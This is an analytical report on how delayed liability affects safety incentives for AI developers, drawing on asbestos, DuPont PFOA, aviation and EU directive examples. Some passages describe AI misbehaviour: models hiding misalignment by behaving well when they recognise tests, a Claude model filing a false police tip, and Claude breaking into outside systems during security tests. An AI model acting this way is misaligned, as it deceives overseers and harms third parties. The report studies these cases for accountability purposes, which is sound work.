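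Before the ruling, the law depended on where the plant was. In seven of the regional federal circuits, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary, and in three of those seven, having the power to control it could be enough. The other circuits already used a narrow rule. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2018) used this difference as a natural experiment, comparing plants in the seven circuits, where the ruling gave parents new protection, with plants in the circuits where little changed.

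Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. Many parents had plants in both groups, so Akey and Appel could compare plants that had the same owner, and releases of the same chemical, in the same year. In the five years after the ruling, emissions into the ground, such as waste in landfills, rose by about 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the comparison group. An earlier draft put the increase at nearly 10%. Among plants with publicly traded parents, it was about 17%.

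The affected plants also became about 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes in ways that reduce pollution. Output and employment barely changed, so the extra pollution did not come from extra production. As the theory predicts, the increase came mainly from subsidiaries with poor credit scores, because a parent's liability matters most when the subsidiary can't pay for the cleanup. The increase was also larger when the parent was close to financial distress.

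Investors also seem to have noticed. Around the oral arguments in March 1998, shares in the parent companies most exposed to the ruling did about 1% better than those of other parents. They showed no similar gain when the decision came out, perhaps because investors already expected it.

The comparison assumes that both groups of plants would have followed the same trend without the ruling. Akey and Appel can't prove this, but the trends were similar before 1998, and the result didn't depend on any single circuit. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional economic change is an unlikely explanation.

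The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Plants report their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the records show no release into the ground. The estimate therefore combines plants that released more with plants that started releasing something, and doesn't mean every plant released 5% to 9% more. Akey and Appel measured pollution, not illness or cleanup costs. They also did not test whether the effect grew with the delay before a cleanup, though Superfund often deals with sites that have already closed.

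The closest AI parallel is a developer that puts a risky medical product in a subsidiary with little money. The *Bestfoods* evidence suggests that the developer will spend somewhat less on safety if courts protect it from the subsidiary's liabilities.

### The asbestos bankruptcies and their trusts

Even a large, profitable company can become unable to pay if enough late claims arrive. Johns-Manville, the biggest US asbestos maker, was in the Dow Jones Industrial Average when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It had more than $2 billion in assets, but about 16,500 people had already sued it and it expected tens of thousands more to follow.

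The court had to provide for people who would not fall ill for decades. Under the plan that took effect in 1988, the company stayed in business and a trust funded partly with its shares took over the asbestos claims. Calhoun and Hiller (1988) see the bankruptcy as a way to balance the interests of present and future victims, and disagree with critics who called it a travesty of justice. If the first claimants to sue had taken all the money, none would have been left for later ones.

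But the trust ran short of cash within two years. When it resumed regular payments in 1995, it paid 10% of each claim's value, and later cut this to about 5%. Other asbestos companies also set up trusts. The US Government Accountability Office counted 60 in 2011, which had paid out about $17.5 billion by the end of 2010. RAND found in 2010 that the median trust paid 25% of a claim's value.

The bankruptcies also moved the loss to other firms. Once the main manufacturers stopped paying in full, lawyers looked for anyone else who had sold, installed or used asbestos, which helps explain why the number of defendants passed 8,000. A firm that played a small part in the harm could end up paying for a larger firm that had gone bankrupt.

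Congress wrote the Manville model into bankruptcy law in 1994, but only for asbestos. A court can send all present and future asbestos claims to a trust and also protect the bankrupt company's parent and insurers from those claims.

### Placing the liabilities in a new company

Some solvent companies have since tried to get the protection of bankruptcy without going bankrupt themselves. Texas law lets a company divide itself in two and choose which assets and debts each half receives. It can put its liabilities in one half, which then files for bankruptcy while the other carries on as before. Lawyers call this the "Texas two-step."

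In 2021, Johnson & Johnson moved claims that its talc powder had caused cancer into a new company, which then filed for bankruptcy. To answer the charge that it was cheating claimants, Johnson & Johnson promised the new company funding, which the new company valued at about $61.5 billion. A federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy in January 2023 because a company with that much funding was not in financial distress. A second attempt failed that July. In March 2025, a Texas bankruptcy judge rejected a third attempt, worth about $9 billion, because of problems with the claimants' vote and with the legal protection the plan gave to other parties. Johnson & Johnson then returned to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts.

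Georgia-Pacific has had more success. Its new company, Bestwall, filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017 to deal with asbestos claims, and the federal appeals court for that region refused to end the case in August 2025. The suits against Georgia-Pacific were on hold for most of that time, although it could afford to pay. The tactic's success therefore depends heavily on where the new company files.

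An AI developer might delay claims for years this way, but would find it harder to get permanent protection. In the Purdue Pharma opioid case in 2024, the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot free people or companies that are not bankrupt from claims unless the claimants consent. The Court left the exception for asbestos in place, but there is no such exception for AI.

In *Spinning Off Carbon*, Hester expects companies with large carbon emissions to combine subsidiaries, spin-offs and bankruptcies in this way to limit climate claims. This could create "carbon zombies," companies that exist mainly to hold liabilities and are unlikely to earn enough to pay them.

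### Which AI firms could pay

A developer worth more than a trillion dollars could pay a $100 million claim with less than 0.01% of its value. It is not judgment-proof for most latent errors, and would bear the full cost of a successful claim. But market value is not cash, and it depends on future profits, which a flaw serious enough to bring hundreds of billions of dollars in claims could also destroy. Insurance would not help much with a loss of that size, as Anthropic has warned its investors.

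A start-up that builds a product on the developer's model is much more likely to have closed. If its yearly chance of disappearing is 20% instead of 5%, S falls from 0.45 to 0.30 at a mean latency of 8 years, even if every surviving start-up could pay in full. If the start-up is sold, a company that buys its shares gets its liabilities too, but one that buys only its assets usually does not. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensed its technology without buying the company. After such a deal, the old company keeps its liabilities but may have little left to earn money with.

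A hospital or bank that deploys the product is easier to find and more likely to still exist, and it has its own duties to patients or borrowers. US credit discrimination law, for example, applies mainly to lenders, so a bank can't avoid a claim by blaming its software supplier. Software companies may share liability in hiring cases. In 2024 a judge let Derek Mobley's suit against Workday proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Large banks could pay most such claims, but a few hundred at once might bankrupt a small hospital.

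The publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may be the hardest to collect from. Copies keep working after the publisher has closed or moved on, and it may have earned nothing from the users who caused the harm. Its license usually disclaims liability. The disclaimer doesn't bind an injured patient who never agreed to it, but the patient may have nobody to sue, or may have to sue a publisher in a country where a court judgment is hard to enforce. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer that builds a free open-source component into its product is liable if the component is defective, even when the component's developer is exempt.

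### How contracts and joint liability move the loss

Suppose a hospital uses a start-up's dosing tool, which runs on a large developer's model. Years later, patients prove $100 million of harm. The court finds the start-up 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the developer 20%. Under separate liability, each firm pays only its own share. Under joint liability, the patients can collect the whole amount from any of the three, and the firms then settle up among themselves. An indemnity changes who pays in the end. The table assumes that the hospital and the developer can pay and that indemnities have no cap.

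| Situation | Developer pays | Start-up pays | Hospital pays | Patients go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three firms can pay | $20m | $50m | $30m | $0 |
| Start-up has closed, separate liability | $20m | $0 | $30m | $50m |
| Start-up has closed, joint liability | $40m | $0 | $60m | $0 |
| Same, and hospital indemnified the developer | $0 | $0 | $100m | $0 |
| Same, but developer indemnified the hospital | $100m | $0 | $0 | $0 |

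In the joint liability row, the hospital and the developer divide the start-up's share in proportion to their own fault. Joint liability doubles what each expects to pay if the start-up closes, which gives the hospital a reason to test the tool and ask whether the start-up is likely to last. Under separate liability, neither firm has a reason to worry about the start-up's $50 million share, and the patients bear that loss.

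The EU directive makes firms that are liable for the same damage jointly liable. It also lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component it uses, which moves more of the loss to the larger firm. Many US states have cut back joint liability, so the outcome there varies by state.

Contracts often leave the deployer with more than its share. An indemnity from the start-up is worthless once the start-up has closed. The large developer's indemnity may not cover injuries, and its contract may cap its liability for everything else at a year's fees. Under such a cap, a hospital that paid $200,000 a year would recover at most that much of its $60 million. The cap doesn't bind patients, who can still sue the developer directly, but it may be difficult for them to show ten years later that the model was at fault and not the start-up's changes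 or the hospital's settings.

The Horizon case followed a similar pattern even though the developer, Fujitsu, could pay. The British government owns the Post Office, and public money has funded most of the redress.

For most latent AI errors, the loss that insurance doesn't cover will therefore probably fall on deployers, and on victims where the deployer can't pay or isn't liable. Large developers are more likely to pay when one flaw in the model has harmed people at many deployers, because the common pattern makes it easier to prove where the fault lies. A hospital can test a dosing tool on its own patients and stop using it, but only the developer can retrain the model, and it has less reason to do so when liability caps and the difficulty of proof protect it.

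## Testing, record-keeping and the incentive not to know

A firm can take care by preventing errors it knows about or by looking for errors that nobody has noticed. In most of the examples so far, the firm knew about the flaw and had to decide whether to fix it. A firm has to find a latent error before it can fix it, and liability can discourage the firm from looking even when it encourages repair.

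### Liability for risks nobody knew about

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that its new dosing tool has a serious flaw, but doesn't know what the flaw might be. The flaw, if it exists, will do $20 million of harm. A thorough search would find it and costs $500,000, and the repair would cost another $2 million. Finding and repairing a flaw therefore saves $18 million, and a 1 in 10 chance of that is worth $1.8 million. After subtracting the cost of the search, society gains $1.3 million on average.

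Under strict liability with full payment, the developer gains the same $1.3 million and therefore searches. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) showed that strict liability generally gives firms the right incentive to learn about the risks they create. Negligence does too if the court asks whether the firm should have searched. If the court looks only at how the firm dealt with the risks it knew about, searching costs the developer money and brings it no benefit, because it isn't liable for risks it didn't know about.

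Late claims weaken the developer's incentive to search for flaws more than its incentive to repair them. With S at 0.19, the developer would still repair a flaw it knew about, because the repair would cost $2 million and save $3.8 million. But it would lose about $300,000 on average per search, because it pays for every search and finds a flaw only one time in ten.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), an asbestos case, New Jersey's Supreme Court held manufacturers liable for failing to warn of a danger even if nobody could have known of it when they sold the product, partly reasoning that this would encourage them to invest in safety research. Two years later, in a case about an antibiotic that discolored children's teeth, the court largely returned to judging manufacturers by what they knew or could have known, but required them to prove that the knowledge was unavailable.

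Ben-Shahar examined in a 1998 article whether courts should judge products by hindsight. Under a hindsight standard, a court in 2040 wouldn't have to work out what engineers could have known in 2027. The standard also rewards developers for inventing new tests, not just for running existing ones. But liability can't prevent a flaw that no affordable research could have found. It can only raise the product's price, and insurers struggle to set premiums for a danger that nobody has imagined.

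Holding a developer liable because a better design came later is harder to justify than holding it liable for a danger discovered later. If a developer's improved 2030 model could be used to prove that its 2027 model was defective, the developer would have a reason to delay the improvement. The European Union's product liability directive addresses this problem by establishing that a better product or a later update does not by itself make the earlier version defective.

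Teitelbaum and co-authors make a different argument for negligence liability. When a court sets a standard of care for a newly discovered risk, other firms learn about the risk from the ruling. This could help small hospitals that don't follow AI research, although a ruling about a late claim may reach them long after they have replaced the model.

### Why a firm might not want to know

A test that finds a flaw can later prove that the firm knew about it. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after a fire in one of its Pintos badly burned a 13-year-old passenger. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced amount in 1981. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision, and without those tests it would have been harder to show that Ford knew of the danger.

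The incentive not to know is strongest when a product has already hurt people. Suppose a dosing tool has done $12 million of harm that nobody has noticed, and will do another $10 million if the developer leaves it unchanged. As in the example with a mean latency of 8 years, the developer expects to pay for 45% of any harm that stays hidden. Assume also that testing and repair cost very little, and that every victim who learns of the flaw claims successfully.

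| What the developer does | Total harm | Developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $22m | $9.9m |
| Tests, repairs the tool and tells the victims | $12m | $12.0m |
| Tests, repairs the tool and keeps quiet | $12m | $5.4m |

If the developer has to tell the victims what it finds, it saves $2.1 million by not testing, although the test would prevent $10 million of harm. Before launch there are no past victims, so this conflict doesn't arise. If the tool causes $2 million of harm a year and $10 million of harm is still to come, the developer starts to prefer not testing after about four years. Early testing is therefore in the interest of both the developer and the patients.

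Concealing test results can increase a company's liability, even though it looks like the cheapest option. An engineer may disclose the results or a lawsuit may uncover them, and a court might then award punitive damages or suspend the limitation period because of the concealment. Still, DuPont managed for years to control what outsiders learned about one of its chemicals.

The best evidence of this incentive comes from the lawyers, described earlier, who withhold investigators' findings from the companies that were hacked. Schwarcz, Wolff and the researcher Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches. They found that the lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and increasingly asked them not to write a final report at all. The lawyers had reason to worry about written reports, because in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One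 to hand over an investigator's report on a hack, despite the bank's argument that it was confidential legal work. The interviews show that the practice is common, but not how many later hacks a written report would have prevented.

Insurers can weaken or strengthen the incentive not to know. Trout notes that critics have documented insurers encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by hiding information. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could instead require a structured forensic report before they settle a major AI claim. Claimants' lawyers would want that report too, so firms would probably resist the requirement unless the law limited the report's use in court.

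### The EU defense for undiscoverable defects

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is judged objectively, so a manufacturer gains nothing by not knowing about a flaw that a standard test would have revealed. In a 1997 case about the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice added that knowledge counts against the manufacturer only if it was accessible. The court's legal adviser gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to read.

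Under the older directive, courts looked at what was discoverable when the product went on the market. The new one also refers to the period when the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which includes any time the manufacturer can supply updates. Suppose nobody could have found a flaw in 2027, but researchers publish a test for it in 2030. A developer that can still update the tool will probably have no defense if the flaw injures a patient in 2031. The outcome for a patient injured in 2029 is less clear, because the directive doesn't specify how courts should treat knowledge that arrives after the injury.

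A manufacturer also has a defense if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The defense doesn't apply if the defect was caused by software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. A developer therefore can't use this defense for a medical tool that became unsafe as the patient population changed, if it could have kept the tool safe with an update.

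National governments can remove the defense for undiscoverable defects. They may keep existing laws that do so if they notify the European Commission by December 9, 2026. New laws must be limited to specific types of product and justified by the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg removed the defense for all products under the older directive. Developers normally sell the same model across Europe, so they have some reason to look for unknown flaws even if only a few countries remove the defense.

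### What counts as discoverable in a large model

The defense would fail for most of the latent errors documented so far, even if the directive covered the harm, because routine checks would have exposed them. Some discoverable flaws still go unnoticed for a long time. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter).

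Misalignment is much harder to find. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and it may behave well whenever it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, but it also listed reasons for doubt, including that the company's models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

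Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the available methods would detect a higher risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may score well only because training taught it to do well on the tests.

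A developer could use such statements to argue that a hidden misalignment was undiscoverable in 2026. But courts have rejected the defense when a manufacturer knew that a type of flaw existed but could not tell which items had it. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court rejected it in a case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of an invisible crack, since the industry knew that some bottles cracked. In 2001 an English judge rejected it in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C, even though no test for the virus existed when some of the patients received the blood.

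By that reasoning, published warnings about misalignment weaken the defense because they show that developers knew of the risk. A developer would answer that "a model may have hidden aims" is much vaguer than "some bottles have cracks." That answer seems stronger for a new kind of failure than for one researchers have already demonstrated in other models.

The accessibility rule raises another problem, because AI companies keep much of their research secret. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That evidence concerned the speed of AI research, not defects. But if a company kept a method of finding flaws equally secret, its competitors could argue that the knowledge was inaccessible to them, though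 the company itself could hardly do so.

### How long records last

Proving a late claim usually depends on old records. The EU's AI Act, a safety law separate from the liability directive, requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Developers must also keep technical documentation, which describes how a high-risk system works and how they tested it, for ten years after the system goes on the market.

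Those duties have not started. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment moved the start date for many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Systems on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

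The next table uses the earlier discovery model to show how much harm would be discovered before each period ends. It assumes that the harm happens on the day the product goes on the market.

| Period | Length | Discovered in time, mean latency 8 years | Discovered in time, mean latency 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for logs, AI Act | 6 months | 6% | 2% |
| Decision records, Earnest settlement | 4 years | 39% | 15% |
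| Technical documentation, AI Act | 10 years | 71% | 33% |
| Longest claim period, EU directive | 25 years | 96% | 63% |

A firm that keeps logs only for the legal minimum will have deleted them before almost all latent errors are discovered. It can keep them longer, but EU privacy law requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need, so a hospital must be able to justify storing logs containing patient data for decades.

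Suppose a dosing tool that counts as high-risk goes on the EU market on September 1, 2028. In March 2029 it recommends doses that slowly damage a patient's kidneys. The hospital and the developer may delete the logs from September 2029, and the developer may discard the technical documentation from September 2038. The patient's kidneys fail in early 2041. That March, the patient reads about a study that links the tool to overdoses.

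The patient can sue until March 2044, well inside the 25-year limit for injuries that are slow to appear. The hospital's records still show the dose the patient received, but not what the tool recommended, which test results it used or whether a doctor changed the dose. The patient may therefore be unable to prove a claim that is still in time.

### Disclosure duties and presumptions

Under the EU directive, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a very large volume of logs. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that claimants in many member states had no such right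 before.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court will sometimes presume part of this:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- It presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
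- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. In the kidney case, the study could help the patient show that the tool was probably defective. Kidney failure is a typical result of the overdose, so the court could then presume that the defect caused it. The developer might want to reply that a doctor had overruled the tool, but the developer deleted the log that would have shown this. The presumptions therefore give a careful developer a reason to keep records.

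A duty to disclose evidence helps less if there is no study to disclose. The duty covers only evidence the defendant still has, so a developer that lawfully deleted its logs years earlier probably has not breached it. Similarly, US courts can penalize a firm for destroying evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, but usually not for routine deletion before then.

Nor do these rules help people who lost a job or a loan, whose claims fall outside the directive.

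Developers might test less if a court can order them to hand over the results. The directive limits this effect by making a developer liable whether or not it knew of the defect. An incriminating test can cost a developer much more under negligence law, or where a court can award punitive damages for knowing about a danger.

### A false police tip

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on October 9, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable."

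The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. This also meant the police had no reason to ask who had sent it, so the error might have stayed hidden if Anthropic had not found it. Two months is a long time for a false lead in a murder case, but much shorter than the years it took to expose the biased lending model.

A developer that keeps records can still miss incidents if it doesn't search them fully. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which record what its models did, found three incidents but missed some transcripts from runs where the model had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed the gap and found a fourth incident, from January.

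Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that review found no other cases as serious. If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only six months, the record of the January incident could have been gone before anyone found it.

These were mostly Anthropic's own tests and training runs, where the company could store everything. When a hospital uses a model, the contract may require the developer to delete the data quickly, and the hospital may not have the staff to search its own logs. A developer can use AI to review millions of records, but only if it has kept them.

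### Warning and repair after the sale

Many US states require a seller that discovers, or should have discovered, a serious danger after the sale to warn the customers it can identify and reach. Sellers usually do not have to recall or repair a product unless a regulator orders it. The EU directive is stricter about software, since a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

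An AI developer can often repair its product for every customer overnight, so a duty to repair costs it much less than it costs a car maker. Warning people is harder. The developer of a medical tool, for example, may know which hospitals use it, but only the hospitals know which patients they treated with it.

Repairing a product without warning its users can hide the original defect. In 2006 a General Motors engineer approved a stronger ignition switch but kept the old part number. The older switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM did not start recalling the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund accepted 124 death claims. The change came to light after an expert working for a victim's family compared old and new switches. Investigators could make a similar comparison for an AI model only if someone had kept the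 old version.

The effect of a duty to warn depends on what triggers it. A duty that applies only to flaws the developer actually knows about gives it a reason not to test. In the earlier example, the developer expected to pay $9.9 million if it didn't test and $12 million if it tested and told the victims.

A duty that also covers flaws the developer should have found can correct this, but only if staying ignorant costs the developer more than knowing. In the example, damages for failing to look would have to exceed the victims' losses by about 21%. A duty to repair without a duty to warn would also give the developer a reason to test, since it would then expect to pay only $5.4 million. That would protect future patients, but those already injured might never learn what caused their injuries.

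## What delayed liability did to safety in other industries

Most of the calculations so far have used invented figures. Evidence from real companies is harder to find, and much of it concerns liability in general rather than delay. For example, neither the *Bestfoods* study nor the fuel tank study compared early payment with late payment. The clearest evidence on delay comes from one company, DuPont.

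### DuPont's choice in 1984

DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the nonstick coating. PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. By 2003 DuPont's plant in West Virginia had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it.

Shapira and Zingales reconstructed what DuPont knew from thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits. By 1981 its scientists had learned that PFOA could pass from pregnant workers to their babies. Two of the seven babies they monitored had birth defects. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water around the plant, and tests found PFOA in it.

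In May 1984, nine heads of DuPont business units met to decide what to do about PFOA. The company could stop using it, keep using it but cut the emissions with an incinerator, or change nothing. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but stopping would have put $100 million to $200 million in yearly profits at risk. DuPont kept using PFOA without the incinerator and more than doubled production.

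The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total at 1984 values. Shapira and Zingales estimate that the pollution caused at least $369 million in health damage to the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts. They counted only the six diseases that an independent science panel later linked to PFOA, used the low end of the panel's ranges and left out environmental damage. Even if the incinerator had prevented only a tenth of that harm, its benefit to society would have exceeded its cost.

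DuPont paid almost nothing for the pollution until 2005. Its largest settlement came in 2017, 33 years after the meeting.

### Where the 19% comes from

Shapira and Zingales calculated the minimum chance of getting caught at which the incinerator would have paid off for DuPont's shareholders. They assumed executives knew in advance exactly what the company would pay if caught.

In 2005 DuPont settled a class action for $107 million, agreed to finance a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million, and paid a $16.5 million regulatory settlement. In 2017 it settled about 3,500 personal claims for $670.7 million. These total about $1.14 billion.

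The calculation discounts these payments at 9.8%, the interest rate on short-term US government debt in 1984. At that rate, a dollar paid in 2005 was worth 14 cents in 1984, and a dollar paid in 2017 was worth less than 5 cents. The 2005 payments were therefore worth about $66 million in 1984 and the 2017 payment $31 million, for a total of $97 million, the roughly $100 million mentioned earlier. Spending $18.8 million to avoid that loss makes sense only if the chance of it is above 19%.

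Shapira and Zingales also describe $1 billion paid in 2017 as equal to $100 million in 1984. At their discount rate, a single $1 billion payment in 2017 would be worth only $46 million in 1984. The $100 million figure is right for the actual payments because DuPont made some of them 12 years earlier.

The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Later payments, 1984 value | Incinerator, 1984 value | Chance needed |
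|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | $97m | $18.8m | 19% |
| Incinerator runs only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA | $97m | $15.2m | 16% |
| DuPont pays $1 billion, all of it in 2017 | $46m | $18.8m | 41% |
| Discount rate of 13.5% | $43m | $11.8m | 27% |
| No delay, same payments adjusted only for inflation | $372m | $18.8m | 5% |

The $18.8 million matches the cost of running the incinerator forever, so a 2013 end date lowers the threshold. The 13.5% rate is the ten-year government bond yield that the article's appendix gives for the month of the meeting. The original calculation seems to treat the whole monitoring program as paid for in 2005. Monitoring normally takes years, so the payments were probably worth less in 1984 than in the calculation, and the threshold was probably higher.

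The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of delay. It removes only the 4.2% yearly inflation that people expected in 1984. If DuPont had faced the same bill immediately, a 5% chance of being caught would have justified the incinerator. The delay raised that threshold almost fourfold. Shapira and Zingales say the delay weakened deterrence by a factor of ten, but part of that drop comes from ordinary inflation.

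Even if DuPont had been certain to be caught, its expected liability share, S, would have been only about 26% of the estimated health costs. With a 19% chance of being caught, S was about 5%. Payments after 2017 hardly change this calculation. For example, another $1 billion paid in 2025 would lower the threshold from 19% to about 16%.

### What the executives expected

Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was below 19%, because DuPont was caught only through a series of unlikely events:

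- Through a family connection, farmers whose cattle had died found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. Bilott spotted a single mention of PFOA among tens of thousands of documents.
- DuPont's own lawyers had written frank emails without realizing that the other side could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just let people exposed to a toxic substance claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
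- Bilott's team spent settlement money on a study of about 65,000 people, which made it possible to link PFOA to disease.

If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%. At those odds, the expected payment was worth $6 million in 1984, far less than the cost of the incinerator. Without the delay, it would have been worth $23 million, slightly more than the incinerator's cost, so delay alone could have changed the decision.

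This argument probably makes detection look too unlikely. Almost any discovery seems improbable when someone lists the steps that led to it, and DuPont could have been caught in other ways. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks they had kept to themselves. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined, so many of them had evidently thought they could stay silent.

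The executives may also not have made this kind of calculation. The 1984 memo omitted important findings, but it recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard. In 1991 DuPont executives turned down a request to fund further research, deciding to "do the study after we are sued." The figures show that polluting could have been profitable, but they don't prove that DuPont polluted for that reason.

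### How far one case can go

DuPont is only one company, and researchers could study it because the harm came to light. If another company had installed an incinerator in 1984 for fear of lawsuits, there would have been no scandal and no court files to examine. The case therefore can't show how often late liability fails. Companies that were never caught are also missing from the record, which biases the evidence the other way, because late liability deterred them even less.

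Shapira and Zingales say they are not estimating how common such behavior is. They chose DuPont because it seemed an unlikely offender, with a good reputation, long-term plans and enough money to pay for safety. This makes the case more informative than one about a company near bankruptcy. If a 33-year delay could make pollution profitable for DuPont, a good reputation and plenty of money are not enough to prevent it.

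The nearest AI equivalent is a developer that knows its model is harming people who can't detect the harm. A lender's rejected applicants may know as little about the scoring model as DuPont's neighbors knew about PFOA. The comparison is weaker when the developer doesn't know about the flaw either. Interest rates were also unusually high in 1984. Discounted at 4%, DuPont's later payments would have been worth about $390 million, four times as much. A developer using that rate would care much more about a late claim, though many firms demand far higher returns on their own projects.

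### Small aircraft after 18 years

The makers of small aircraft faced liability for planes they had built decades earlier. Cessna and Piper had been building planes since 1927 and Beech since 1932, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, a statute of repose that ended the makers' product liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old.

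The 18-year cut-off for lawsuits under the General Aviation Revitalization Act (GARA) runs from the aircraft's delivery to its first buyer, and a new part gets its own 18-year period. According to AVweb's *GARA*, a federal appeals court treated the flight manual as part of the aircraft, so revising the manual can restart the period. AI developers often revise their instructions, so a similar cut-off for AI could raise the question of whether a revision restarts the period.

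About two-thirds of the small planes in the United States were already over the 18-year age limit when the law took effect. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this sudden change to test whether people take more care when they can no longer sue the maker. They sampled 20,000 planes from the federal aircraft register and followed them from 1982 to 2003. They compared accidents in planes over and under 18 years old before and after the law, controlling for the model, the year of manufacture and the usual effects of age.

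Once liability ended, accidents became about 11% less likely, falling from 7.4 to about 6.6 a year for every 1,000 planes. Among planes that turned 18 in the years after the law, the drop was almost 12%. When the researchers pretended that the law had passed in 1987, they found no drop, which suggests that turning 18 does not by itself make a plane safer. Comparing only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a decline of about 15%, but this could have been chance. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) later published a revised version, and Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post about it, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, puts the decline at 13.6%.

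Owners seem to have used their planes less and more carefully. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and the share of flying done at night, already low, fell by about two-thirds. The evidence that owners flew fewer hours overall was weak, partly because the survey covered only two years after the law.

Measuring precautions was harder because records of seat belt use and inspections existed only for planes that had crashed, and careful pilots crash less. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that investigators blamed on the weather alone. Unexpected bad weather should affect careful and careless pilots alike, so these accidents give a rough picture of how pilots generally behaved. After liability ended, the planes in these accidents were about 14.5% more likely to have had an inspection in the past year. More crews also wore seat belts and filed flight plans.

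The effect on deaths is uncertain. The 2008 version estimated that the law would prevent about 58 deaths in a year like 1993, which assumes that fatal accidents fell along with the others. But its breakdown found a decline only in minor accidents. Tabarrok's post on the 2012 version reports that major accidents not involving mechanical failure also fell.

### Pilots, patients and the makers' designs

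A plane that turned 18 in 1995 had left the factory in 1977, so its maker could not respond to the new law by changing the original design. This is the study's main strength, because it means the decline in accidents probably came from the people who owned and flew the planes. For the same reason, the study can't show whether makers designed later planes less carefully because their liability would end after 18 years.

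The earlier model suggests that the 18-year cut-off itself may have had little effect on design, because delay had already removed most of the incentive that the law took away. If a plane is equally likely to crash in each of its 40 years of use, 55% of its accidents happen after year 18. But a maker with a discount rate of 8% and a 5% yearly chance of disappearing gives those accidents only about 9% of the total weight it gives to accidents over the plane's life.

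Some evidence suggests that liability had influenced designs before then. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) reports that liability led aircraft engineers to pay more attention to how parts fail and how people survive crashes, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the changes prevented.

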